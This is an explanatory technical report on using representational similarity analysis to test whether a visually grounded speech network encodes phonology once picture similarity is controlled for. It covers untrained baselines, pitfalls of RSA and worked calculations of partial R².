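# Testing whether internal representations explain linguistic similarity when visual similarity is a confounder

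## The question and the three similarities it compares

Researchers often want to know whether a neural network trained on language encodes some linguistic property, such as the sounds that make up a sentence or its grammatical structure. One common test is to feed the network many sentences and check whether pairs that produce similar activity inside it also have similar linguistic descriptions. If they do, researchers usually conclude that the network encodes the property. That conclusion can be wrong if the two kinds of similarity correlate because both depend on a third, which statisticians call a confounder.

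Spoken image captions give a clear case. Suppose a network has learned to match spoken captions with photographs, and two of the photographs show children on a beach. People describe them as "two children play on the beach" and "a child runs along the beach", so the captions share words and therefore sounds. The network will tend to produce similar activity for these two captions, because the photographs are similar and it was trained to find the right photograph for each caption. Over thousands of pairs, similarity in sound will then correlate with similarity in activity. The activity may encode the sounds of the captions, or it may encode only what the photographs show, which correlates with the sounds because people use similar words for similar scenes.

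Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi ran into this problem in *Analyzing analytical methods* (2020), which compares ways to detect phonology, the sound structure of language, in speech networks. They described each utterance by its phonemes, the smallest units of sound that can change the meaning of a word in a given language. In English, for example, changing the "d" sound in "pad" to a "t" sound gives "pat". Chrupała points out in *Visually grounded models of spoken language* (2021) that a string of phonemes leaves out much of what a recording contains, including the speaker's identity, tone of voice, tempo and background noise.

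### The network and its data

A neural network passes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called its activations, and training adjusts the weights that govern this step. Chrupała and colleagues analysed three such networks. Two transcribe speech into text. The third, which is the relevant one here, is a visually grounded speech model, which learns to match spoken captions with the images they describe. It has two separate branches, following the design in *Language learning using Speech to Image retrieval* (Merkx, Frank and Ernestus, 2019).

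The image branch starts from ResNet-152, an existing image-recognition network that converts a photograph into a list of numbers called image features. Merkx and colleagues ran ten crops of each photograph through ResNet-152 and averaged the results into one vector of 2,048 numbers. A single linear layer then maps this vector into a space that images and captions share.

The speech branch receives the recording as a sequence of short slices, each described by 39 numbers that summarise the sound spectrum, its energy and how both are changing. A convolutional layer halves the number of time steps. Four recurrent layers then carry information from one time step to the next in both directions, so the activations at any moment depend on the sounds before and after it. Each of these layers produces 2,048 numbers per time step. Finally, an attention layer takes a weighted average over time to produce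 one vector for the whole caption.

Training pulls the vectors of matching captions and images together. For a caption $c$, its own image $i$ and a wrong image $i'$, the penalty is

$$\max\big(0,\ \cos(c,i') - \cos(c,i) + \alpha\big),$$

where the cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. A mirror-image term compares the right caption with wrong ones. The penalty vanishes once the right image beats the wrong one by the margin $\alpha$, which Merkx and colleagues set to 0.2. Nothing in this objective refers to phonemes or words. Whatever phonology the network acquires is a by-product of matching speech with pictures.

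The training data come from Flickr8K, a collection of 8,000 Flickr photographs with five written captions each. Crowd workers later read the captions aloud, which gave about 46 hours of speech from 183 speakers. According to Chrupała, the workers did not see the photographs. A picture therefore could not directly influence a reader's intonation or pace, and could affect the recording only through the caption's wording, which someone else had already chosen.

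At test time the speech branch receives only audio. It interacts with the image branch only when someone compares their final vectors, so a researcher can record the activations for a caption without showing the network a picture. The confounder enters through the weights, because training rewarded the speech branch for turning sound into whatever helps to pick out the photograph. Training therefore encourages the branch to treat "kids" and "children" alike. Chrupała describes a related network, built by Kamper and colleagues to find recordings that contain a given keyword, which confuses "boys" with "children", although the two words share no phonemes.

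Visual similarity is a greater concern as a confounder in the higher layers, which are closer to the comparison with the image, than in the lower layers, which are closer to the sound. *Representations of language in a model of visually grounded speech signal* (Chrupała, Gelderloos and Alishahi, 2017) reports that, in an earlier model of the same kind, information about meaning tended to grow richer from layer to layer, while information about form first rose and then levelled off or fell. Merkx and colleagues saw something similar when they trained classifiers to decide, from the activations of each layer, which of 460 words a caption contained. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored 0.54 on the input features and 0.68, 0.80 and 0.75 on the first, second and third recurrent layers of their three-layer version. They suggest that the later layers become more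 specialised for the matching task. If a top layer still appears to encode phoneme strings, that result should therefore be checked. Chrupała and colleagues used a top layer to illustrate the problem.

### Why compare similarities

Activations can't be compared with phonemes directly because the two have no common format. The activations are a list of 2,048 numbers, while the phonemes are a sequence of symbols whose length varies from caption to caption, so no position in the list corresponds to, say, the third phoneme.

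Neuroscientists had the same difficulty with brain recordings. To test a computational model against measured brain activity, they had to say which unit of the model corresponded to which recording channel. *Representational Similarity Analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) introduced the method of the same name, or RSA, to avoid this problem. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, explain that RSA works because it describes each stimulus by its relations to the other stimuli rather than by the dimensions that encode it, so researchers don't have to match dimensions across systems.

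In practice a researcher

- chooses a set of stimuli, such as $n$ spoken captions,
- computes the similarity of every pair within the first space, say the activations of one layer,
- computes the similarity of the same pairs within the other space, say phoneme strings, and
- correlates the two lists of similarities.

A set of $n$ captions has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so five captions give 10 pairs and a thousand give 499,500. RSA studies typically use Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the values in the two lists. Chrupała and colleagues used Pearson's $r$, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the points follow a straight line when the two lists are plotted against each other. An $r$ of 1 means that every point lies on a rising line, and an $r$ of 0 means that there is no linear trend.

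Chrupała and Alishahi (2019), in *Correlating neural and symbolic representations of language*, showed that this freedom from a common format extends to linguistic descriptions that are not vectors. Any description works if one can define a similarity between two instances of it. The main alternative is a diagnostic classifier, a small model that learns to predict a label from the activations. This method becomes awkward when the target is a whole structure, such as a syntax tree.

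Researchers still use RSA to study speech networks. *Lost but not erased* (2026) compares networks over 500 stimuli to test whether a model that learned one language and then another keeps traces of the first. Khaous and Wisniewski apply RSA to vowels in fifteen languages.

### Activation similarity (X)

Captions differ in duration, so a layer produces more activation vectors for some than for others, but cosine similarity is defined only for two vectors of the same dimension. The usual solution is pooling, which reduces each utterance to one vector. Chrupała and colleagues tried both a learned weighted average and a plain average (mean pooling), and used mean pooling in the analysis that controls for visual similarity.

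A toy layer with only two units shows the arithmetic. Suppose caption A lasts three time steps with activations (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 2), and caption B lasts two steps with activations (1, 1) and (1, 3). Averaging over time gives (2, 1) for A and (1, 2) for B. The cosine of two vectors $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ is

$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = \frac{\sum_k a_k b_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k a_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k b_k^2}},$$

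which here comes to $(2\cdot1 + 1\cdot2)/(\sqrt5\cdot\sqrt5) = 4/5$. The activation similarity X of the two captions is 0.8. With a real layer the sums run over 2,048 units, and nothing else changes.

Cosine similarity depends only on the direction of the vectors, so multiplying all of one caption's activations by ten would not change it. Averaging over time steps discards their explicit order, but some information about order can survive because a recurrent layer's activations at each step already depend on the surrounding sounds.

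### Label similarity (Y)

For phonology, the label of a caption is its phoneme string. The edit distance between two strings (also called the Levenshtein distance) is the smallest number of single-symbol insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Chrupała and colleagues divide it by the length of the longer string and subtract the result from 1:

$$Y = 1 - \frac{\text{edit distance}(a,b)}{\max(|a|,|b|)}.$$

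Identical strings score 1, and strings without a single phoneme in common score 0. Take "a dog runs", which has 8 phonemes, and "a dog jumps", which has 9 (the "j" of "jumps" counts as one phoneme, written dʒ):

| | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a dog runs | ə | d | ɔ | g | r | ʌ | n | – | z |
| a dog jumps | ə | d | ɔ | g | dʒ | ʌ | m | p | s |
| edit | | | | | substitute | | substitute | insert | substitute |

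Four edits turn one string into the other, so $Y = 1 - 4/9 = 0.56$.

Turning "a dog runs" into "a child swims", which has 10 phonemes, takes at least 8 edits, so $Y = 1 - 8/10 = 0.2$. The captions share no content words but still score above zero because both begin with "a" and end in the same consonant. The measure also ignores how similar two phonemes sound, so replacing "n" with "m", a closely related nasal, counts the same as replacing "n" with a vowel.

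For syntax, the label is a parse tree, and a tree kernel takes the place of the edit distance. The kernel counts the fragments that two trees share. Large trees share more fragments because they have more, so Chrupała and Alishahi normalise the count. They compare each tree with itself, multiply the two counts, and divide the shared count by the square root of that product, so that identical trees score 1.

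The tree for "the apple" is a noun phrase made of a determiner and a noun. It contains six fragments: the determiner with its word, the noun with its word, and the noun phrase with neither, either or both of the words filled in. The tree for "the dog" also contains six. The trees share three fragments, so with all fragments weighted equally their similarity is $3/\sqrt{6\cdot6} = 0.5$. For English sentences, Chrupała and Alishahi first replaced every word with the same placeholder. This makes the two phrases identical, so they score 1, as they should if the question is only about structure. The replacement also controls for a confounder, since without it two sentences could count as syntactically similar merely because they use the same words.

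### Visual similarity (Z)

Each caption belongs to a photograph, and each photograph has a vector of image features. The visual similarity Z of two captions is the cosine of their photographs' feature vectors, the same formula used for X. Z does not depend on any property of the recordings.

Two captions of the same photograph therefore have Z = 1 by construction, no matter how much their wording differs. For example, "a dog runs" and "a brown animal crosses the lawn" might both describe one picture. If a layer's activations differ between those two captions, a difference between pictures cannot be the reason.

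### How the picture can produce the agreement

If a network's top layer reproduced the image features of the right photograph and kept nothing else, X would equal Z for every pair of captions, so X and Z would have the same correlation with Y. If captions of similar pictures shared enough words to give a correlation of 0.3 between Z and Y (an invented figure), RSA would also give 0.3 for phonology, even though the layer contained no phonology beyond what the picture implies. A network whose top layer stored only the phoneme string would also give a positive correlation, so the sign of the raw correlation cannot distinguish the two networks. Its size may not either, because a layer that encodes phonemes weakly could also score 0.3.

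The two networks come apart among pairs with equal visual similarity. In the picture-copying network, pairs with the same Z also have the same X, so X has no variation left with which to follow Y. In the phoneme-storing network, X goes on tracking Y. Few pairs in real data have exactly the same Z, so analysts use linear regression to make the comparison across all of them. Linear regression predicts one variable as a weighted sum of others,

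$$\hat{Y} = b_0 + b_1 Z + b_2 X,$$

and chooses the weights $b_0$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ that make the sum of squared prediction errors as small as possible. The analyst fits the model once with Z alone and once with X added. The coefficient of partial determination, or partial R², is the share of the error left by Z that disappears when X comes in. For the picture-copying network it is zero.

The network must use sound, since audio is its only input. The control tests whether a given layer preserves differences in sound beyond those that go with differences between pictures. A layer could score zero on this test even if the network matches speech with photographs well.

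### The order of work

The analyst first computes the raw correlation between X and Y and compares it with the same correlation for an untrained copy of the network. The analyst then controls for Z and checks that control, because a poor measure of visual similarity leaves some of the confounder's influence in place, while too broad a control can remove some of the phonology being studied. The next step is a significance test that accounts for pairs that share a caption, since those pairs are not independent. If the answer is still unclear, the remaining option is to redesign the comparison, for example by choosing captions in which sound and picture vary independently.

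## Reading the raw correlation before any control

The raw correlation is Pearson's $r$ between activation similarity and label similarity over all pairs of captions. A positive value supports only the claim that, for these captions and these two similarity measures, pairs with more similar phoneme strings tend to produce more similar activity in the layer. Squaring $r$ gives the share of the variance in one set of similarities that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for, so an $r$ of 0.3 corresponds to 9%.

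Researchers usually want to conclude more than this, for example that the network learned about phonemes during training, or that it uses phonemes to find the right photograph. Visual similarity is one reason these conclusions may be wrong. Other reasons apply to any network, even one that doesn't use pictures.

### Untrained networks also score above zero

An untrained network has random weights, but its activations still depend on its input, so similar inputs tend to produce similar activations. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) used small networks that receive 32 binary inputs. One task was to report the value of a single input. A linear classifier could recover that value with at least 98% accuracy from the last hidden layer of an untrained network.

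Chrupała and colleagues measured the same effect in speech. They took three networks, the visually grounded model and two speech recognisers, and compared each with a copy that had random weights. They built one recogniser to resemble the visually grounded model as closely as possible and trained it on the same spoken captions. It got about 24% of words wrong. The other recogniser is a much stronger transformer, with an error rate of 2.6% on clean recordings. Each layer of a transformer combines information from all time steps at once, without recurrence.

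They analysed the layers of each network in four ways, leaving out only the transformer's two convolutional layers, which were too large:

| | Single time step | Whole utterance |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic classifier | predicts which phoneme the speaker is producing | predicts which phonemes occur anywhere in the utterance |
| RSA | correlates cosine similarity with whether two time steps have the same phoneme | correlates the cosine similarity of pooled vectors with phoneme-string similarity |

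With whole utterances, both methods clearly separated the trained networks from the random ones. In the visually grounded model, this difference began at the first recurrent layer. Most analyses showed the strongest evidence of phonemes in the top two recurrent layers, where confounding by visual similarity is also the greatest concern.

The results differed for single time steps. Training had a large effect on the classifier's scores for the transformer, but in the visually grounded model the trained copies and the untrained, randomly initialized copies scored about the same at every layer. The untrained recurrent networks even became more informative about phonemes in their higher layers.

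Chrupała and colleagues attribute this to how recurrent layers pass information from one time step to the next. Even with random weights, each additional layer recombines the features from the layer below and adds some of the surrounding sound, and both can make it easier for a linear classifier to tell phonemes apart. Engineers have long used this effect in reservoir computing, which passes a signal through a random network and trains only a simple model on the output. In a random transformer, by contrast, the first layer already mixes the whole recording into every time step, so the activations are close to noise and adding layers doesn't help.

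Random recurrent networks do much worse than trained ones on whole utterances, partly because of pooling. Their activations average out to roughly zero over time, which leaves little to distinguish one caption from another. This gap therefore doesn't show that the random network's individual time steps lack information about phonemes.

Chrupała and colleagues recommend that researchers always report the untrained baseline, since most of their random networks scored well above zero. They also advise against relying on one method, because the widely used single-step classifier alone would have led them to conclude that training barely affects how recurrent networks encode phonology.

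The untrained baseline shows how much of the score training accounts for. But the visually grounded model learns about pictures only through training, so a gap between the trained and untrained copies would be expected whether the network learned phonology, the content of the photographs, or both. Separating the two requires controlling for visual similarity.

### How much training adds in sentence encoders

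Chrupała and Alishahi ran the same kind of comparison on written sentences, with syntax trees as the labels. They tested InferSent, a recurrent network trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and BERT, a 24-layer transformer trained mainly to fill in missing words. They also included a "bag of words", which uses no network and only counts how often each word occurs in the sentence.

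They used a second score alongside plain RSA because RSA compares two similarity structures as wholes. A network might encode sentence length precisely enough for a classifier to recover it, but if it also encodes many other things, two sentences of equal length can still have quite different activations. The correlation between similarity in activations and similarity in length would then be low.

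Their alternative, RSA-regress, has trainable weights and works as follows.

1. Choose a set of reference sentences (they used 200).
2. Describe every other sentence by its activation similarity to each reference sentence, which gives a list of 200 numbers.
3. Describe the same sentence by the similarity of its syntax tree to each reference tree, which gives a second list of 200 numbers.
4. Fit a linear regression that predicts the second list from the first, with a penalty on large weights.
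5. Correlate the predictions with the true values on sentences that the regression has not seen.

The regression can give more weight to the reference sentences most informative about syntax, so it can find syntactic information that makes up only a small part of the overall similarity. It resembles a diagnostic classifier in this respect, but also works when the label is a whole tree.

The table gives the correlations for 2,002 English sentences. The parameter λ sets how much large tree fragments count. At λ = 1 all fragments count equally, and at λ = 0.5 larger ones count for less.

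| Encoder | RSA, λ = 0.5 | RSA, λ = 1 | RSA-regress, λ = 0.5 | RSA-regress, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.18 | −0.01 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| InferSent, untrained | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| InferSent, trained | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| BERT last layer, untrained | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| BERT last layer, trained | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| BERT best layer, untrained | 0.14 | −0.07 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
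| BERT best layer, trained | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

At λ = 0.5, untrained InferSent reaches 0.24, and training raises this only to 0.30. A reader who saw only the 0.30 could easily credit training with all of it. Untrained InferSent also scores higher than the last layer of trained BERT, so comparing raw scores between different networks can be misleading.

Chrupała and Alishahi argue that subtracting the untrained score from the trained one is a reasonable way to measure the effect of learning for plain RSA, but not for RSA-regress. Their evidence comes from an artificial language of arithmetic expressions such as ((6+2)-(3+7)), for which they trained a recurrent network to move each operator in front of its numbers. At λ = 0.5, the untrained network had an RSA score of −0.33, meaning that expressions with more similar trees produced less similar activations. After training, the score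 was 0.53, so training shifted the correlation by 0.86, which is more than the trained score alone would suggest.

RSA-regress gave 0.63 for the untrained network and 0.96 for the trained one. The difference of 0.33 is hard to interpret because the regression may predict the trees from quite different aspects of the activations in the two networks. Training could have replaced one source of information with another, and the difference in scores would not show this. Chrupała and Alishahi therefore suggest reporting plain RSA alongside RSA-regress.

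### A low score does not show that the information is missing

RSA on single time steps gave low correlations in all three speech networks, and these barely distinguished trained networks from random ones. In the transformer, however, the classifier showed a strong effect of training at the same scale, so RSA had failed to detect phoneme information that was present.

One likely reason is the label. For a pair of time steps, label similarity is 1 if both have the same phoneme and 0 otherwise. English has around 40 phonemes, so only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs match. When one of two variables takes only the values 0 and 1, Pearson's $r$ equals

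$$r = \frac{M_1 - M_0}{s}\sqrt{p(1-p)},$$

where $M_1$ and $M_0$ are the mean activation similarities of matching and non-matching pairs, $s$ is the standard deviation of activation similarity over all pairs, and $p$ is the fraction of pairs that match. Suppose matching pairs are more similar than the others by one full standard deviation. If half of all pairs matched, $r$ would be 0.5. If only 5% match, the same difference gives an $r$ of 0.22.

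The maximum possible correlation also falls as matching pairs become rarer. If activation similarity follows a bell curve and every matching pair is more similar than every non-matching pair, $r$ is only about 0.80 when half of the pairs match and 0.47 when 5% do. A researcher who judges an $r$ of 0.2 against a maximum of 1 would therefore underestimate the agreement.

Chrupała and colleagues mention this restriction only as a possible explanation, and it is probably incomplete. The factor $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ is the same for trained and random networks, so it shrinks the gap between them but can't remove it. Another likely cause is that cosine similarity reflects every source of variation in the activations, while a classifier can learn to ignore the irrelevant ones. A speaker's voice or background noise may greatly change the activations at a single time step, which lowers the correlation even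 if a classifier could still identify the phoneme.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, trained small networks on two tasks at once. The easy task was to report the value of one binary input, and the hard task was to report whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even. The networks learned both tasks perfectly, and in both cases a linear classifier computed the answer from the last hidden layer. But the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in that layer's activity, compared with around 5% for the hard feature.

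As a simplified example of the effect on RSA, suppose a layer encodes only these two features, along separate directions, and the easy one has ten times the variance of the hard one. The correlation between the squared distance separating two inputs' activations and whether the inputs differ on the easy feature is $10/\sqrt{10^2+1^2}$, or 0.995. For the hard feature, it is $1/\sqrt{10^2+1^2}$, or 0.10. The hard feature would look almost absent in RSA, even though the layer encodes both features without error.

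Lampinen and colleagues trace the imbalance to two main causes. One is that networks learn easy features earlier, and features learned earlier tend to take up more variance. When the researchers trained the hard task first, the imbalance shrank but did not disappear. The other is that a network can compute a complicated feature in several ways, each with its own pattern of activity, so there is no single pattern to find. Features present in 10% of the training examples also took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in half of them.

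Simple features don't always dominate a network's representations. Lampinen and colleagues trained image networks to report an object's colour, texture and shape, of which colour was the easiest to learn and shape the hardest. Standard convolutional networks mostly represented colour, as expected, but ResNets, which add shortcut connections between layers, favoured shape. A researcher therefore can't correct a low score by assuming that the feature was hard to learn. It is safer to run a classifier or an RSA regression on the same activations before concluding that a layer lacks the information.

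### Different systems can score alike

In the earlier example, the network that copies the picture and the one that stores phonemes both gave a positive correlation with phoneme strings. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, show that this happens in practice. In what they call a "mimic effect", two systems that respond to different features of the input end up with similar patterns of similarity because those features vary together across the stimuli.

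Their simplest case uses points on a plane. One system compares two points by the distance between them, and the other by the angle between them as seen from the origin. In the first dataset, the points form two clusters centred on (1, 8) and (8, 1). Points in different clusters are far apart and lie in different directions, so the two systems' similarities correlate strongly. In the second dataset, the centres are (1, 1) and (8, 8). They are the same distance apart as before, about 9.9 units, but they lie in the same direction, so the cosine between them is 1 instead of 0.25. Angles no longer reliably separate the clusters, and the correlation between the two systems is low.

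Neither system changed between the two datasets. Dujmović and colleagues call this dependence on the stimuli a "modulation effect". A correlation measured for the speech network on Flickr8K captions likewise depends on both the network and those captions. The same layer could give a different value on a collection where similar pictures were less likely to have similarly worded captions.

In the next experiment, Dujmović and colleagues trained an image-recognition network on photographs from ten categories and measured how far apart the categories were in its activations. They then made a second version of the photographs in which the position of a single pixel indicated the category. They chose the ten positions so that the distances between them closely matched the distances between the categories in the first network, with a correlation above 0.9. A second network trained on these images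 classified them perfectly, but its accuracy dropped to near chance when the researchers removed the pixel, because it had learned to rely on the pixel and could not recognise the objects.

When both networks processed images that contained the pixel, their RSA score was close to that of two normally trained networks. The score was much lower when the researchers placed the pixels so that the distances between them did not follow the distances between categories. It was low in every case when the images did not contain the pixel.

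Dujmović and colleagues took 3,200 images that another group had shown to macaque monkeys and added a small white patch to each, whose position indicated the image's category. A network that relied entirely on the patch matched the recordings from the monkeys' visual cortex as well as a network trained on ordinary photographs did.

In their last experiment, the researchers placed the pixels without using any brain data, so that they could not tune the positions to produce a match. They followed only the natural grouping of the categories, with animate things closer to each other than to inanimate things, and faces closer to each other than to bodies. The resulting networks matched human brain recordings for 92 images as well as a normally trained network did, while networks trained with randomly placed pixels did worse. Any feature that follows the same grouping could produce such a match,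 but Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that one explains the results of earlier studies.

Networks can also look alike because they share one prominent feature. Lampinen and colleagues used RSA to compare networks trained on an easy task, a hard task, or both. The networks trained on both looked very similar to those trained only on the easy task and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Even networks trained on the same hard task did not look particularly similar to each other.

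Dujmović and colleagues anticipate the defense that RSA was only ever meant to compare geometry, the pattern of distances between stimuli, and not the mechanism that produces it. Some philosophers hold that a representation simply is a set of such relations, and on that view two systems with the same geometry represent the stimuli in the same way. Dujmović and colleagues answer that the geometry still changes with the choice of stimuli, and that researchers usually want to know which features a system responds to. They object to drawing conclusions about mechanism from RSA, but they recommend using it to compare a system with a matrix of similarities derived from a specific hypothesis.

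The speech study is closer to this recommended use because its phoneme similarities come from an explicit definition, not from a second network or a brain, so researchers know exactly what phoneme-string similarity means. The mimic effect can still occur, since picture similarity can produce the agreement, but the researchers could name this likely confounder in advance and measure it. When both sides of a comparison are complex systems that respond to natural images, the confounder may be anything in the images, and Dujmović and colleagues know of no statistical method that can fully remove it.

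The opposite error is also possible. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows that two networks can perform the same task equally well and still have different similarity matrices. Its basic example is a network that encodes a direction on a circle with four units. The units' preferred directions are 90° apart, and no unit responds to directions more than 90° from its own.

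Suppose a network has four units, each with its own preferred direction, and the test directions are 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. If the preferred directions match the test directions, each test direction activates exactly one unit, and neighbouring directions have a similarity of 0. If all four preferred directions are rotated by 45°, each test direction activates two units, at about 0.71 each, and shares one of them with each neighbour. The similarity of neighbours is then 0.71 × 0.71, or 0.5. A linear readout can recover the direction perfectly in both cases, so the rotation doesn't change what the network can do.

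Adding units reduces the effect. When each unit responds to half the circle, the largest possible change in similarity falls from 0.5 with four units to 0.10 with eight and 0.02 with sixteen. But training can bring the effect back. In one experiment, 15 units gradually lined up along only four directions, and the similarities then kept drifting with further training.

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth found the same pattern when they trained 1,000 networks to reproduce rotated versions of a handwritten Japanese character. Among networks with 15 active units, the measured similarity of two images 25° apart correlated at 0.76 with how far the units' preferred angles had shifted from a reference position. The networks' accuracy in reproducing the image barely correlated with this shift (0.03).

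The equivalence holds only for tasks that treat all rotations alike. If the task gives upright images a special role, for example, the position of the units matters. Captions have no obvious counterpart to rotation, so it is unclear how much this affects speech networks. But two training runs of the same network may be equally good at the task even when their correlations with phoneme strings differ, so such differences call for caution.

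### Encoding a property is not the same as using it

Even if the raw correlation is high, the untrained network scores much lower, and a classifier finds the phonemes, the trained network may not use them to match captions with photographs. The time steps of the untrained recurrent networks contain information about phonemes, but those networks don't perform any task with it. A trained network could likewise retain phoneme information from the sound input while using other information to find the photograph.

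Testing whether a system uses information in its activations requires changing the relevant part of them and checking whether the output changes as expected. Lampinen and colleagues adopt a standard from neuroscience and philosophy under which a pattern of activity counts as a representation of something only if researchers can reliably decode that information from it and if altering the pattern changes the system's behaviour in the expected way. RSA does not directly provide either kind of evidence.

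Lampinen and colleagues carried out such an intervention on one of their small networks. For each feature, they estimated the difference in average activity between inputs with the feature and inputs without it. They then shifted the activity for every test input by a positive or negative multiple of this difference. Shifting it along the direction for the easy feature reversed all the network's answers on the easy task and none on the hard task. Shifting it along the direction for the hard feature reversed all the answers on the hard task and none on the easy task, unless the shift was extremely large.

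The hard feature accounted for only a small part of the variance in the network's activity, so it needed a smaller change than the easy one. The network still depended on it completely for the hard task. The size of an RSA score is therefore a poor guide to how much the network depends on a property, even when an intervention confirms that the network uses it.

A comparable experiment on the speech network would shift a caption's activations along the direction associated with a particular phoneme, then check whether the network ranks a different photograph first. Chrupała and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, so their results concern what the layers encode, not whether the network uses phonemes to find the photograph.

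## Computing the coefficient of partial determination

The coefficient of partial determination, or partial R², compares two linear regressions that predict phoneme similarity, one from visual similarity alone and the other from both visual similarity and activation similarity. Chrupała and colleagues used it to control for visual similarity.

### The procedure

1. Choose the pairs of captions and compute three numbers for each pair: activation similarity X, label similarity Y and visual similarity Z. This gives a table with one row per pair and three columns.
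2. Regress Y on Z by least squares. Subtract each prediction from the true value of Y, square the differences and add them up. This sum is the squared error $e_{Y\sim Z}$.
3. Regress Y on X and Z together, estimating all the weights afresh, and compute the squared error $e_{Y\sim X+Z}$ in the same way.
4. Subtract the second error from the first and divide the result by the first:

$$R^2_{\text{partial}}(Y,X\mid Z) = \frac{e_{Y\sim Z}-e_{Y\sim X+Z}}{e_{Y\sim Z}}.$$

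A value of 0 means that activation similarity did not reduce the error, and a value of 1 means that the two predictors together predict phoneme similarity perfectly. Chrupała and colleagues give the same formula, but their list of variables misprints X for both the activation similarities and the visual similarities. The second X should be Z.

Both regressions need an intercept, and both must use the same pairs. Some statistical software drops any row with a missing value. If a few activation similarities are missing, the larger regression runs on fewer pairs, and its sum of squared errors falls only because it has fewer terms.

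Published papers often report R² values instead of squared errors. The R² of a regression is 1 minus its squared error divided by the total squared deviation of Y from its mean. That total cancels out of the formula above, which leaves

$$R^2_{\text{partial}} = \frac{R^2_{Y\sim X+Z}-R^2_{Y\sim Z}}{1-R^2_{Y\sim Z}}.$$

Freidling and Zhao (2023), in *Optimization-based Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding using Partial Correlations*, define partial R² in this second form. They study how much an unmeasured confounder could change a causal estimate, such as the effect of education on earnings. The second form is also useful for checking someone else's control, because it needs only two R² values.

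### A worked example

Suppose a layer gives the following correlations over a set of caption pairs (the figures are invented):

- $r_{XY} = 0.50$ between activation similarity and phoneme similarity,
- $r_{XZ} = 0.60$ between activation similarity and visual similarity, and
- $r_{YZ} = 0.40$ between phoneme similarity and visual similarity.

The activations have a raw correlation of 0.50 with the phonemes, but they correlate even more strongly with the pictures. Part of the 0.50 may therefore come from the pictures rather than from phonology.

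To keep the numbers readable, we scale Y so that its squared deviations from the mean add up to 1,000, which is the total squared error from predicting the mean for every pair. A regression on visual similarity alone has an R² of $0.40^2 = 0.160$, so it reduces this error by 160, to 840.

With two predictors, the R² also depends on how strongly the predictors correlate with each other:

$$R^2_{Y\sim X+Z} = \frac{r_{XY}^2+r_{YZ}^2-2\,r_{XY}\,r_{YZ}\,r_{XZ}}{1-r_{XZ}^2} = \frac{0.25+0.16-0.24}{0.64} = 0.266.$$

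Adding activation similarity lowers the error to 734.4. This removes 105.6 of the 840 that visual similarity left unexplained, so the partial R² is $105.6/840 = 0.126$.

Activation similarity alone would have removed 250 of the original 1,000. It removes much less in the second regression because visual similarity has already explained some of the same variation.

The analyst can also add the predictors in the other order. Activation similarity alone leaves an error of 750, and adding visual similarity lowers it only to 734.4, a reduction of 2%. In this example, the second predictor therefore adds little when it is visual similarity but a fair amount when it is activation similarity.

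### The same result from residuals

A residual is the part of a value that a regression fails to predict. The second way to compute partial R² is to remove visual similarity from both of the other variables and correlate what is left:

1. Regress Y on Z and keep the residuals.
2. Regress X on Z and keep the residuals.
3. Compute Pearson's $r$ between the two sets of residuals. This is the partial correlation.
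4. Square it.

Suppose X, Y and Z each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The regressions then predict that Y is 0.4 times Z and that X is 0.6 times Z. Take a pair of captions whose photographs are one standard deviation more similar than average. Their phoneme strings should be 0.4 standard deviations more similar than average, and their activations 0.6. If the actual values are 1.0 and 1.2, both residuals are 0.6. Pairs like this, whose phoneme strings and activations are both more similar than their photographs predict, make the partial correlation positive.

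The three original correlations are enough to compute it without going through the individual pairs:

$$r_{XY\mid Z} = \frac{r_{XY}-r_{YZ}\,r_{XZ}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{YZ}^2)(1-r_{XZ}^2)}} = \frac{0.50-0.24}{\sqrt{0.84\times0.64}} = 0.355.$$

The square of 0.355 is 0.126, the same partial R² as before.

The two methods agree because of the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, which Peng Ding's textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) covers in detail. By this theorem, the weight of X in the larger regression equals the slope of a simple regression of the Y residuals on the X residuals. In the example, both are 0.41. The two regressions also leave identical errors. Partial R² is therefore the share of the sum of squared Y residuals that a straight-line fit on the X residuals removes. With a single predictor, this share equals the squared correlation between the two sets of residuals. Freidling and Zhao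 prove the equality for both samples and populations.

The analyst needs to remove Z from both variables. Removing it only from X and correlating the residuals with the original Y gives a correlation of 0.325 instead of 0.355. Removing it only from Y gives 0.284.

The direction of the two regressions also matters. *Extending Modified Module Analysis to Include Correct Responses* (Yang, Wells and colleagues, 2020) uses partial correlations to study answers to a 30-question physics test. Strong students get most questions right, so correct answers tend to correlate whatever the questions are about. The researchers controlled for each student's total score to remove this effect, and could then identify groups of questions that require similar reasoning. Their formula is the one above, but their explanation in words reverses the regressions, making Z the variable to predict. An analyst who followed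 the words would get 0.82 in this report's example.

### Swapping X and Y

Swapping X and Y doesn't change the partial correlation, so it doesn't change partial R² either. We can check this by scaling activation similarity (X) so that its squared deviations add up to 1,000, then predicting it from the other two variables. Visual similarity alone leaves a squared error of 640. Adding phoneme similarity lowers the error to 559.5, so partial R² is again $80.5/640 \approx 0.126$.

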